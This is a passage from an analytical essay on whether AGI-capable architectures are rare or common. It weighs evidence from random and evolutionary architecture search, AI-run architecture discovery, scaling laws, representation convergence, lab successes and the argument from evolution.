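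Shah then applied the fragility argument to the researchers. If they work by trial and error, their research is itself a local search through ideas, and how they found the right search to run still needs explaining. Shah also asked why they would go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion one without first trying $10 million. Researchers with a good theory might expect the result to appear only at $1 billion, but those working by trial and error have no such reason to skip the $10 million search.

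Ofer accepted this and added a $100 million search just before the final one. Ofer considered it an open question whether this smaller search would produce something close to AGI, and thought the larger one might succeed by luck. Ofer meant that a local search sometimes ends up somewhere much better than most runs do, which takes far less luck than starting on top of a fragile solution.

### Why almost-working designs should come first

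Shah answered that a $1 billion search can test at most ten times as many architectures as a $100 million search, if the architectures stay the same size. If the larger search picks them at random, it has at most ten times the chance of finding an AGI, whether or not the design is fragile.

He then supposed that designs aren't fragile and gave each one a quality score drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all n draws fall below some score x is x^n, and from this the expected best score works out as

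n/(n + 1)

The expected best of 100 draws is 0.990, and making ten times as many draws raises it by less than 0.01, to 0.999.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that scores are evenly spread. If the share of designs scoring above x instead falls in proportion to 1/x, ten times as many tries raise the typical best score about tenfold. Shah acknowledged that real scores probably cluster nearer the bottom, but replied that researchers would then use gradient descent or evolution instead of random draws. Nobody knows how ability is distributed across architectures, especially at the top, so the example shows only that extra tries can improve the best score very little.

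Ofer objected that a design can be robust to small changes and still be rare. For example, AGI architectures might be only one in 10^10 of those a laboratory's favourite search could produce. Shah thought the real figure would be far smaller. If an architecture involves 1,000 choices with 10 settings each, there are 10^1000 possible architectures, so a unique best one would be 1 in 10^1000. But he argued that almost-AGI architectures must be more common than AGI architectures, say one in 10^9 if AGI architectures are one in 10^10, so a search would very probably find an almost-AGI architecture first.

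In Shah's space of 1,000 choices, 9,000 architectures differ from the best one in a single choice, about 40 million differ in exactly two, and about 10^33 differ in ten. If small differences do little harm, a search has far more chances to find something nearly as good as the best design than to find the best design itself. This depends on the assumption that similar designs perform similarly, because if the best design is fragile, all those neighbours are useless.

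A few months earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah had imagined a search through computer programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. The search first finds programs made of simple rules, such as taking the centre square and blocking the opponent's line. Much later it finds minimax, a method that plays out every possible continuation and never loses. Shah was explaining how a search can produce a program that itself searches, but the order also supports his later argument, since passable programs turn up well before the perfect one. However, minimax isn't a longer list of the same rules, so a search that only added or adjusted rules might never reach it.

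### How much warning a smaller search would give

Ofer replied to the point about near misses by noting that a local search can pass through almost-AGI designs and reach an AGI within the same billion-dollar run. Shah agreed, but maintained that the $100 million search would already have found the almost-AGI designs.

Whether the smaller search would find an almost-AGI architecture depends on how lucky the larger search was. Suppose both searches draw architectures at random and the larger one makes ten times as many draws. The table gives the chance that the smaller search finds at least one almost-AGI architecture.

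| AGI architectures expected from the $1 billion search | Near misses 10 times as common | Near misses 1,000 times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

In the top row, the larger search could reasonably be expected to succeed, and the smaller one would probably have given some warning. In the bottom row, success is a one-in-a-thousand fluke, and there would probably have been no warning. Shah's argument therefore counts strongly against the claim that success without warning is likely, but it can't rule out a fluke. He seems right that near misses usually come first, though Ofer also seems right that a design can be a surprise without being fragile.

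Neither of them had evidence about the landscape of real architectures, and a simulated one is a poor substitute. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the blogger niplav simulates an algorithm that climbs an artificial landscape and can search a wider area the higher it gets. Sudden jumps occurred after the first step in 9 of 14 runs. But niplav generated the landscapes with a method for drawing mountains, and there's no reason to think these landscapes resemble the space of algorithms. Niplav later expressed little confidence in the post.

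AI systems have also improved since 2020, when Shah described them as "very subhuman". Models now do research-level mathematics, so Ofer's condition that nothing before the search had come close to AGI is much harder to meet. A version of the scenario could still apply to the step from today's models to superintelligence.

### Random search in spaces that experts had narrowed

Random search has done surprisingly well in experiments on much smaller problems. Li and Talwalkar compared it with leading methods on two standard tests, CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The Penn Treebank is a collection of text on which researchers measure perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

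Li and Talwalkar used the same search spaces as DARTS, a gradient-based method. They first drew architectures at random and stopped training the weak ones early. The best image network had an error rate of 2.85 percent, against a published 2.89 percent for ENAS, a method that trains a second network to propose designs. On text, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS 56.3. DARTS still did better than random search with early stopping. When the random candidates shared weights, however, random search achieved the best result yet for architecture search on the text test and roughly matched DARTS on the images.

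These comparisons are somewhat unreliable. Repeated runs of the same random search gave noticeably different results, and Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce the ENAS text result using the code its developers first released. None of the 12 recent papers they checked on new search methods supplied everything needed to repeat the work exactly. The sophisticated methods may have had an advantage, but if so, it was small and hard to detect.

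Real, Liang and colleagues argue in *AutoML-Zero* (2020) that the search method didn't matter much because researchers had constructed the usual search spaces to be "dense with good solutions". Gaier and Ha likewise attribute random search's success to the building blocks, which experts had already developed for particular kinds of data. Convolutions, for example, apply the same small filter across a whole image and work very well on pictures. If one cell in ten is good enough, 50 random draws will include a good one 99.5 percent of the time, so a cleverer method can't improve much on random search.

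### Starting from basic mathematics

Real and colleagues tested what happens without those building blocks by searching for complete learning algorithms, each consisting of a model, its starting weights and a training procedure. Each candidate was a short program with three parts. The first set up the memory, the second made a prediction from an example, and the third adjusted the memory after receiving the correct answer.

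The programs could use 65 basic operations, such as multiplying two numbers or taking a sine. Real and colleagues limited the list to operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts. A program built from these operations did not have to contain a neural network, or learn at all.

Good programs could be as rare as 1 in 10^12 in this space, even for a trivial task. The software could test up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, because the tasks were tiny and it recognised programs that did the same thing in different ways. At that speed, a random search on 1,000 cores would take about 28 hours on average to find one program that rare. For harder tasks, random search couldn't make enough progress.

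An evolutionary search could. It began with a population of empty programs and repeated a simple cycle:

1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the one that performs best.
3. Usually make a random change to the copy, such as adding an instruction or altering a number, and put it in the population.

Hundreds of processors ran this cycle for five days, exchanging programs. Evolution discovered small neural networks that learned by gradient descent on data labelled by randomly chosen neural networks. On simplified image tasks, it found programs that beat a simple hand-designed network. Some used techniques that researchers had already invented, such as averaging the weights from different moments in training. When there was little training data, evolution produced something like dropout, which randomly drops some of a program's signals so that the program relies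 less on any one of them.

AutoML-Zero is strong evidence that a search can find good designs even when they are rare. Its evolutionary search used only the scores of earlier programs, with no gradients or theory of learning, and still found designs that random sampling couldn't. There must therefore have been paths of gradual improvement from an empty program to a working learning algorithm.

The cost of each test limits how relevant this kind of search is to superintelligence. At full speed on 1,000 cores, a five-day search could test about four trillion programs. But if a candidate architecture needs a $10 million training run before anyone can tell whether it yields general intelligence, $1 billion pays for only 100 tests, which is too few for evolution because it needs many small steps.

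### AI systems as architecture researchers

With so few tests available, each proposal has to be much better than a random change. Since at least 2023, researchers have used language models to make the proposals. Given the results of earlier experiments, the model generates a new design and the code for it. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Novikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known system of this general kind.

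In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built ASI-Arch, an autonomous system for discovering neural architectures, and applied it to linear attention. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier token, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running memory of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to length, but the model has to select which information to keep.

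Xu and colleagues ran 1,773 experiments on tiny networks with 20 million weights. 1,350 candidate architectures beat DeltaNet, an existing linear attention design, on the measures used in the search. The researchers retested about 150 of these at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art under those conditions. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights and compared their average accuracy on 14 tests.

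| Architecture | Average accuracy | Gain over DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04% | |
| Mamba2 (human design) | 51.38% | +0.34 |
| Weakest of the five | 51.11% | +0.07 |
| Best of the five | 52.01% | +0.97 |

Three-quarters of the candidates beat the baseline, so slightly better designs must be common near DeltaNet, at least at small scale. The gains that remained at the largest size were modest. The five designs gained an average of 0.77 points on tests used in the search and 0.29 points on new ones. All five trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 42 percent more memory. Xu and colleagues trained the finalists on a fixed amount of text without adjusting for the extra computing, which may explain some of the improvement.

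Liu, An and colleagues made a stricter comparison in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026). They gave every architecture the same total computing, so those that needed more computing per word trained on less text. Their AI team consisted of 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile of a different scientific field. One copy at a time proposed a change, two reviewers checked it, and another agent wrote the code. In 80 rounds the team tested 63 architectures with about 150 million weights each. The best one, CFDN, came in round 68.

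The next table compares CFDN with GDN2, the human design the team started from. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Test | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
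| Finding facts hidden in text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

CFDN was still ahead at nearly nine times the size, which is good evidence that the search had found a real improvement. But the small experiments were poor predictors of how large the improvement would be. CFDN's lead in finding hidden facts shrank from about 4 points to 0.4, while its slight deficit on common-sense questions became a lead of almost 2 points. During the search, a quicker version of the hidden-facts test had shown an improvement of 21 points.

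The team's route to CFDN also included a setback. One agent added a second, simpler memory to GDN2, and two others refined it. The next change improved text prediction but made the model worse at common-sense questions and at finding facts. Another agent considered possible reasons and reversed the order in which the two memories were updated, which produced CFDN. A hill-climbing search that accepted only improvements in the overall score could have discarded the design just before the change that made it work. Researchers, human or AI, who can explain a failure can get past some setbacks that would stop a simple local search.

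How the team organised its work also seems to have mattered. When Liu and colleagues removed the scientific profiles, the search found its best design in round 22 and made no further progress. That design scored 0.54 on their combined measure of improvement over GDN2, compared with 1.04 for CFDN. Each result came from a single search, so luck may explain part of the difference.

### How much of the design is in the space

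Both teams supplied a great deal of design knowledge before their searches began. Liu and colleagues let the agents change only the part of the network that carries information along the text. The network's depth, width and other main layers were fixed, as were the optimizer settings. Each training step could take at most 1.2 times as long as GDN2's. Every candidate was therefore a variation on an architecture that people already knew would train well.

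Xu and colleagues imposed fewer limits, but their claim that the gains were achieved without human architectural intuition seems too strong. Their system, ASI-Arch, started from DeltaNet and drew on notes from about 100 papers on linear attention. When they had a language model trace the origins of the design ideas, it attributed 52 percent to that literature, 38 percent to the system's own experiments and only 10 percent to original invention. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was 7 percent. Most of those designs combined familiar components rather than more exotic ones.

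The search procedure can contain design knowledge too. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary coding agent, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a usable architecture in 37 percent of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8 percent. ASI-Arch's best design reduced training error by 6.4 percent and OpenEvolve's best by 0.9 percent.

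If experts replace a space in which one design in 10^12 is acceptable with a space in which one in ten is acceptable, random search needs, on average, 10^11 times fewer tries. Its success in the new space is then partly due to the experts' choice. Good programs are rare in AutoML-Zero's space, but this is weak evidence about a laboratory's chances, because no laboratory starts from an empty program and high-school mathematics.

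That doesn't make a superintelligent architecture common in the spaces that laboratories search. Their creators designed these spaces to contain many small improvements on existing designs, and they do. If superintelligence requires only a long series of such improvements, or an existing architecture with much more training, the experiments are encouraging for anyone trying to build it. If it requires a layout that experts have excluded, no search within these spaces will find it, even one that costs a billion dollars. These searches also test small networks first, so they could reject a design whose advantages appear only in large ones.

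## Whether scaling makes capable systems common

If nearly any sensible architecture became highly capable once it was large enough, it would matter much less which architectures a search could reach. Some supporters of the scaling view believe something close to this. If they are right, working training recipes are common, and an ordinary laboratory with enough computing power has a good chance of using one.

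### Where the scaling view comes from

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the idea. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saw the same pattern repeat over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress levelled off, and somebody overtook them with a more general method and more computing power. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained human knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

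Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, mainly search and learning, and leave out the discoveries themselves. His conclusion doesn't imply that any learning method would work. People designed all the methods that succeeded in his examples, and he notes that modern vision networks still rely on convolution, which is a human design choice.

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor. Its design had hardly changed, but it was far more capable. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen responded with the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong version of the hypothesis holds that "once we find a scalable architecture", researchers can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Branwen said DeepMind held a weaker version, in which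 researchers would need enormous computing power but would also have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind.

Branwen also explained why practice at predicting text might make a model intelligent. A model that guesses characters blindly needs 8 bits of information to correct each one. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. From then on, mistakes that any reader would notice barely change the number of bits. Choosing "he" or "she" at random, instead of always correctly, adds less than 0.02 bits per character. People need about 0.7 bits, and Branwen argued that a model could match them only by mastering the logic, causes and motives behind the text.

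Branwen had long doubted this argument, thinking that there might not be enough text in the world to teach such subtle things, or that the architecture might be unable to learn them at any size. GPT-3 largely removed Branwen's doubts.

### How a scaling law works

Branwen's optimism rested partly on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model's loss falls as it grows. Loss is the error in predicting text that training tries to reduce. They found a power law, which Branwen used in this form:

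loss = 2.57 × C^(-0.048)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). GPT-3 used about 3,640, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much computation, the predicted loss is 1.24, or 28 percent lower.

Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.048), or about 0.9, whatever the starting point. The loss therefore keeps falling, but each further cut of about 10 percent takes ten times as much computing as the one before. Halving the loss requires nearly two million times as much computing.

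In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set how much of each a model needs, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as each increases.

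Kaplan's group had advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models, but Hoffmann's group found that models and data should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this correction made training about 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 computing budgets. The two rules give nearly the same results at the much smaller sizes that Kaplan's group tested, so experiments at that scale couldn't easily have exposed the mistake.

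### Two claims about scale

People who hold the scaling view may mean that most recipes become capable at a large enough scale, or only that a recipe already known to work keeps improving with scale. If the first claim is true, working recipes are common. The second could be true even if only one recipe in a billion worked, as long as somebody had already found it.

Branwen makes the strong hypothesis conditional on finding a scalable architecture, so it is only about continued improvement once one is found. But in the same essay he leans towards the bolder claim, suggesting that recurrent networks, an older type, would probably have worked too and that the transformer's main advantage is efficiency.

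There is good evidence that models built with known recipes keep improving as they get larger, at least as measured by loss. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to transformers with up to about a billion weights and used it to predict the loss of one with 32 billion. The prediction was off by 1.7 percent. But loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and nobody knows how low it would have to fall for a model to be superintelligent.

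To test whether most recipes work, researchers have to train different ones at several sizes and see which improve.

### Architectures that stop improving

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) did this for ten architectures. They trained more than 100 models on the same text for the same number of steps, then trained them further on language tests. The table shows scores on SuperGLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. The three plain transformers had 60 million, 223 million and 738 million weights.

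| Architecture | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Universal Transformer (reuses its layers) | 64.2 | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| Performer (cheaper form of attention) | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| ALBERT (all layers share weights) | 62.0 | 57.2 | 54.1 |

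The plain transformer gained 13 points from Small to Large and the Performer only 1.3. ALBERT lost almost 8 points, although it became slightly better at predicting text. The Evolved Transformer was ahead at the smallest of these sizes and behind at the other two, so a search that tested only small networks would have selected it.

These results are evidence against the claim that most recipes work, but weaker evidence than they might seem. Tay and colleagues ran every architecture in a setup closely based on the one for T5, a well-known transformer, and some of the others might have done better with settings chosen for them. ALBERT was also hard to enlarge fairly because its layers share weights, and even its Large version had only 34 million parameters.

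Gundlach and colleagues tested Branwen's suggestion about recurrent networks more directly by comparing transformers with the LSTM, the leading recurrent design before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

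If the gap keeps widening at the same rate, an LSTM trained on a typical leading budget of 2023 would only match an early kind of transformer trained on 1/352 of that budget. Since the budgets of notable models have been growing about 4.1-fold a year, a laboratory that had stayed with LSTMs would have been about four years behind. That is a long delay in a commercial race, but the laboratory would still have reached the same level eventually.

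The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond these experiments, in which the largest network had 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings might improve the LSTM's results.

They found nothing similar among later improvements to the transformer. When they replaced four modern components with older ones, the curve kept almost the same slope. Most of the changes they tested individually reduced the computing needed by less than half, and the savings overlapped. Combining all the improvements, including the move from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient in a small-scale test, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

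### The return of recurrent networks

The LSTM's poor scaling doesn't seem to be a problem with recurrence in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that can process many tokens at once during training. The comparison covered 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion weights. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer trained with the same amount of computing, across almost five orders of magnitude.

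Their explanation is that the xLSTM doesn't have to compare every token with every earlier one, which leaves more compute for a larger network. Among models that were the best size for their compute budgets, those of the same size had about the same loss, whichever type they were.

The comparison may favour the xLSTM somewhat. Beck and colleagues based the shared training recipe on one developed for an earlier xLSTM, and they compared the xLSTM with a transformer that uses the 2023 Llama 2 architecture. Some of them work at NXAI, the company that hosts the study's code. But even if the xLSTM's advantage disappeared under other settings, it would still be a recurrent network that scales about as well as a transformer.

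Merrill and colleagues compared a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid of the two, using the same data and optimizer settings. Three of every four layers in the hybrid were Gated DeltaNet layers, a recurrent type related to DeltaNet, which AI systems have tried to improve. The researchers trained each architecture at seven sizes and measured it after five amounts of data.

The exponents were statistically indistinguishable, so the three improved at about the same rate. The clearest difference was in B, the amount of data a model needs, which was about 12 percent lower for the hybrid than for the transformer. Merrill and colleagues project that a transformer with a billion weights would need 1.3 times as much text as a hybrid of the same size to reach the same loss, and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion. Their 7-billion-weight hybrid matched their earlier transformer on MMLU, a broad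 multiple-choice exam, after training on about half as much text.

The ranking of designs can still change with scale. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), one recurrent design was worse than an ordinary transformer by 0.014 bits per byte at the smallest budget and by 0.001 at the largest. It was also worse than another looped design at the smallest budget but better at the largest.

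At least three kinds of architecture therefore scale well, and choosing among them seems to change the compute needed for training by a factor of about two. This is good evidence that the transformer isn't the only architecture that scales well, but much weaker evidence that most architectures would, because researchers chose these after years of discarding others. These architectures also share many of the same layers and are trained by gradient descent on similar text.

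### Why the curves look alike

Scaling laws may look similar across architectures because they depend largely on the data. Brill (2024) notes in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* that exponents are often around 0.1 across a wide range of networks and tasks. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that different deep networks follow the same set of laws, although the exponents depend on details such as the training algorithm.

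In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed one explanation, which treats predicting text as a huge collection of separate small tasks. These range from very common ones, such as putting a full stop at the end of a sentence, to very rare ones, such as continuing a proof in an obscure branch of mathematics. Suppose the share of text that depends on the kth most common task is proportional to k^-(α+1), and a model learns the tasks from most to least common. Once it has learned n tasks, the remaining avoidable loss is the sum of the losses from all the rarer tasks, which is roughly proportional to n^-α.

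That is a power law whose exponent comes from the text. With α = 0.1, learning twice as many tasks removes about 7 percent of the remaining avoidable loss. Brill derives a similar distribution of tasks from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed points join into clusters. In his model, inputs that require the same behaviour form a cluster, and the cluster sizes can follow a power law without anyone arranging it.

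If this is right, a better architecture learns more tasks with the same amount of computing, which lowers the curve without making it steeper. Merrill and colleagues explain the hybrid's advantage this way. This account would also explain why so many architectures benefit from scale, since any network that can learn most of the tasks will follow roughly the same curve.

But some architectures can't learn some tasks, and a small design detail can determine whether a model succeeds. Merrill and colleagues tested transformers, purely recurrent networks and a hybrid of the two on a puzzle that requires tracking a series of swaps and then looking up the right item in a list. The transformers and recurrent networks got worse as the puzzle grew, while the hybrid stayed almost perfect. The hybrid's recurrent layers include a factor of 2 that earlier versions lacked. When the researchers removed it,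 the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version of the puzzle fell to 57 percent, not much better than guessing.

But Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear models use this kind of layer without the extra factor, and they work well as language models. So a recipe can apparently be quite robust overall even when particular abilities depend on small choices within it.

### Whether successful networks resemble one another

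If many recipes lead to much the same solution, successful networks should also process information in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether each input had the same nearest neighbours in both. Among 78 vision models, those that were good at more tasks resembled one another more closely. Language models that predicted text better also grouped captions more like the way vision models grouped the matching pictures.

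Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why large networks might converge on the same representations. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that can do many tasks. A larger network can compute a wider range of functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, and they suggest that this bias grows stronger with size, which would push large networks towards the same representations. On this account, good representations are a narrow target, but large networks reach it easily.

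*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) has since challenged the evidence. It showed that common measures of similarity go up with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks score as more similar by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score because researchers usually report the best match. To estimate these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then measured similarity again. After they corrected for these effects, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

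Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned that agreement in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of 1,024 captioned pictures, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5 percent of each item's ten nearest neighbours. In a collection of 15 million, the figure fell to 0.8 percent. Two models may agree on a car's nearest neighbour in a small collection because it contains only one other car. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models continued to agree in the larger collection.

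The dispute is partly about what should count as similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement about which items are related from agreement about how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that measures can disagree because some are much stricter than others. Comparing the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items is a far stricter test than comparing ten among 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for the selection of the best match among many layers can remove a trend that remains when they compare fixed layers. They conclude that overall convergence "remains open".

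Models of the same kind continue to agree with each other, which suggests that different training runs do find related solutions. This is more relevant to the scaling view than whether vision and language models agree, because a language model doesn't have to represent the world as a vision model does to be capable.

However, none of this shows how often a training recipe succeeds. Huh and colleagues found that weak vision models differed from one another much more than strong ones did. If only one recipe in a thousand worked, the few successful networks could still look alike. Convergence is evidence about what successful training produces, but estimating the success rate also requires counting the attempts that failed.

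### How a good recipe fails

A recipe that works can stop working after quite a small change. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is a good example. Take a single weight w whose error is cw²/2, where c is a positive constant. The slope of the error is cw, so with learning rate r, one step of gradient descent gives

new w = (1 - rc) × w

The best value of w is zero. If the learning rate r is 1.9/c, each step multiplies w by -0.9, and after 100 steps w has shrunk to about 0.003 percent of its starting value. If r is about 10 percent higher, at 2.1/c, training fails, because each step multiplies w by -1.1 and after 100 steps w is almost 14,000 times larger than at the start.

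The random weights that a network starts with can cause similar trouble. If each of 100 layers makes a signal 10 percent stronger, the signal ends up almost 14,000 times as strong, and if each makes it 10 percent weaker, hardly anything is left. Modern networks include components that keep signals in a reasonable range, which is one reason people can train networks this deep.

In real networks, the border between settings where training works and settings where it fails is very complicated. In *The Boundary of Neural Network Trainability Is Fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained small networks with many closely spaced combinations of settings and mapped which ones failed. The border was a fractal, showing more detail at every magnification he tried, over more than ten orders of magnitude.

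A target with a complicated border can still be wide, though. Fractal borders make it hard to predict how a training run will turn out when its settings are close to the edge, but developers who choose settings well inside the safe region can mostly ignore them.

A failure to scale up a network can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent when each step used more than 128 examples. But a 2025 study that they cite found only a very small difference between this optimizer and Adam once the settings were right, although researchers had long believed that Adam was better for transformers. Tay and colleagues had a similar problem with the Switch Transformer, which sends each token through only part of the network. Their version with almost 30 billion weights predicted text worse than the one with 3.9 billion, and they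 blamed the way they had enlarged it.

A poor choice of data seems to do less harm. In a large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues discuss, most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. One carefully filtered collection gave a tenfold gain, according to its creators. These differences substantially change how much compute training takes, but they are far smaller than the difference between a working network and a useless one.

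Published results probably make good recipes look more common than they are. Laboratories have little reason to publish failed runs, and companies often have commercial reasons not to. If researchers tried 1,000 recipes and wrote papers about the 20 that worked, a reader might conclude that almost every recipe works, when only 2 percent did. Xu and colleagues did report the overall success rate of their automated search, but all their candidates were variations on an architecture that already worked.

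Sensitive settings also matter less because developers can test them on small models first. They can try many learning rates, see how the best one changes with model size, and use the pattern to choose a value for a large run. Most failures then happen in small runs. This doesn't help with problems that appear only at large scale, or with methods that look harmful in small tests but, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, could become valuable in large ones.

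### What the success of several laboratories shows

Several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, have built highly capable language models. So many successes would be surprising if working recipes were very rare.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how surprising. Suppose that six laboratories tried and five succeeded. Suppose also that a laboratory's chance of success is 0.05 if good recipes are rare and 0.6 if the scaling view is right. These numbers are only illustrations. If the laboratories worked independently, the probability of exactly five successes is 6 × p^5 × (1 - p), where p is the chance for each. The ratio between the two views is therefore

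(0.6^5 × 0.4) / (0.05^5 × 0.95) ≈ 105,000

The evidence would favour the scaling view by about 100,000 to 1. If instead one laboratory found the recipe and the others copied it, there would be only one independent success, and the ratio would be 0.6/0.05, or 12 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the narrow view ten times as likely would be practically certain of the scaling view in the first case, but would give it only about a 55 percent chance in the second.

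The calculation also depends on how many laboratories tried and failed, since each one divides the ratio by about 2.4. With five independent successes and 15 failures, the evidence would slightly favour the narrow view. Nobody has a complete list of the companies that tried to build a leading model and gave up, and it isn't clear which had enough money and computing power for their failure to count.

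There is plenty of evidence that the laboratories weren't independent. They all had access to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Beck and colleagues note that the scaling laws from Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups guided the design of later leading models, and cite reports from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Alibaba and Moonshot both adopted Gated DeltaNet layers after other researchers had published the design. People also carry knowledge between companies. Kaplan and his co-author Dario Amodei both worked on scaling at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. Through distillation, a company can also train its model on the outputs of a competitor's model and so acquire some of that model's abilities.

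Knowing that something is possible helps, even without any technical details. In a 2020 essay, Branwen wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind didn't share OpenAI's belief in scaling, and that months after GPT-3 nobody else had revealed a comparable model. The essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built at all, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

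The realistic ratio is therefore probably much closer to 12 than to 100,000. Copying also makes it hard to distinguish the two claims about scale. If only one recipe in a billion worked, but its discoverers published it, most well-funded laboratories could still succeed by following it. The success of architectures as different as the xLSTM and the transformer is better evidence that capable models can be built in more than one way. The evidence would be stronger if a group reached similar abilities without gradient descent or neural networks, but no group has.

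## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about difficulty

Evolution produced general intelligence without engineers or gradient descent. Over roughly four billion years, random mutations changed the genes of living things, and natural selection kept the changes that helped them reproduce, eventually producing a species that can do mathematics. If an undirected process could do that, the target can't be hopelessly narrow for people who know what they are looking for. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along these lines in the 1970s, comparing intelligence to flight: birds, bats and insects could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

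### The argument in steps

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it was not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it was not hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
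4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Therefore, engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

Inferring that engineers can build human-level intelligence because evolution produced it requires evidence about engineers, which biology can't supply. Someone confident enough in AI researchers wouldn't need the argument from evolution, because such researchers might solve problems that evolution couldn't. The argument also supports only the possibility of human-level intelligence. Extending it to superintelligence requires the further claim that the brain is well short of what is possible. That seems likely, since a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, but the evolution of human intelligence doesn't show it.

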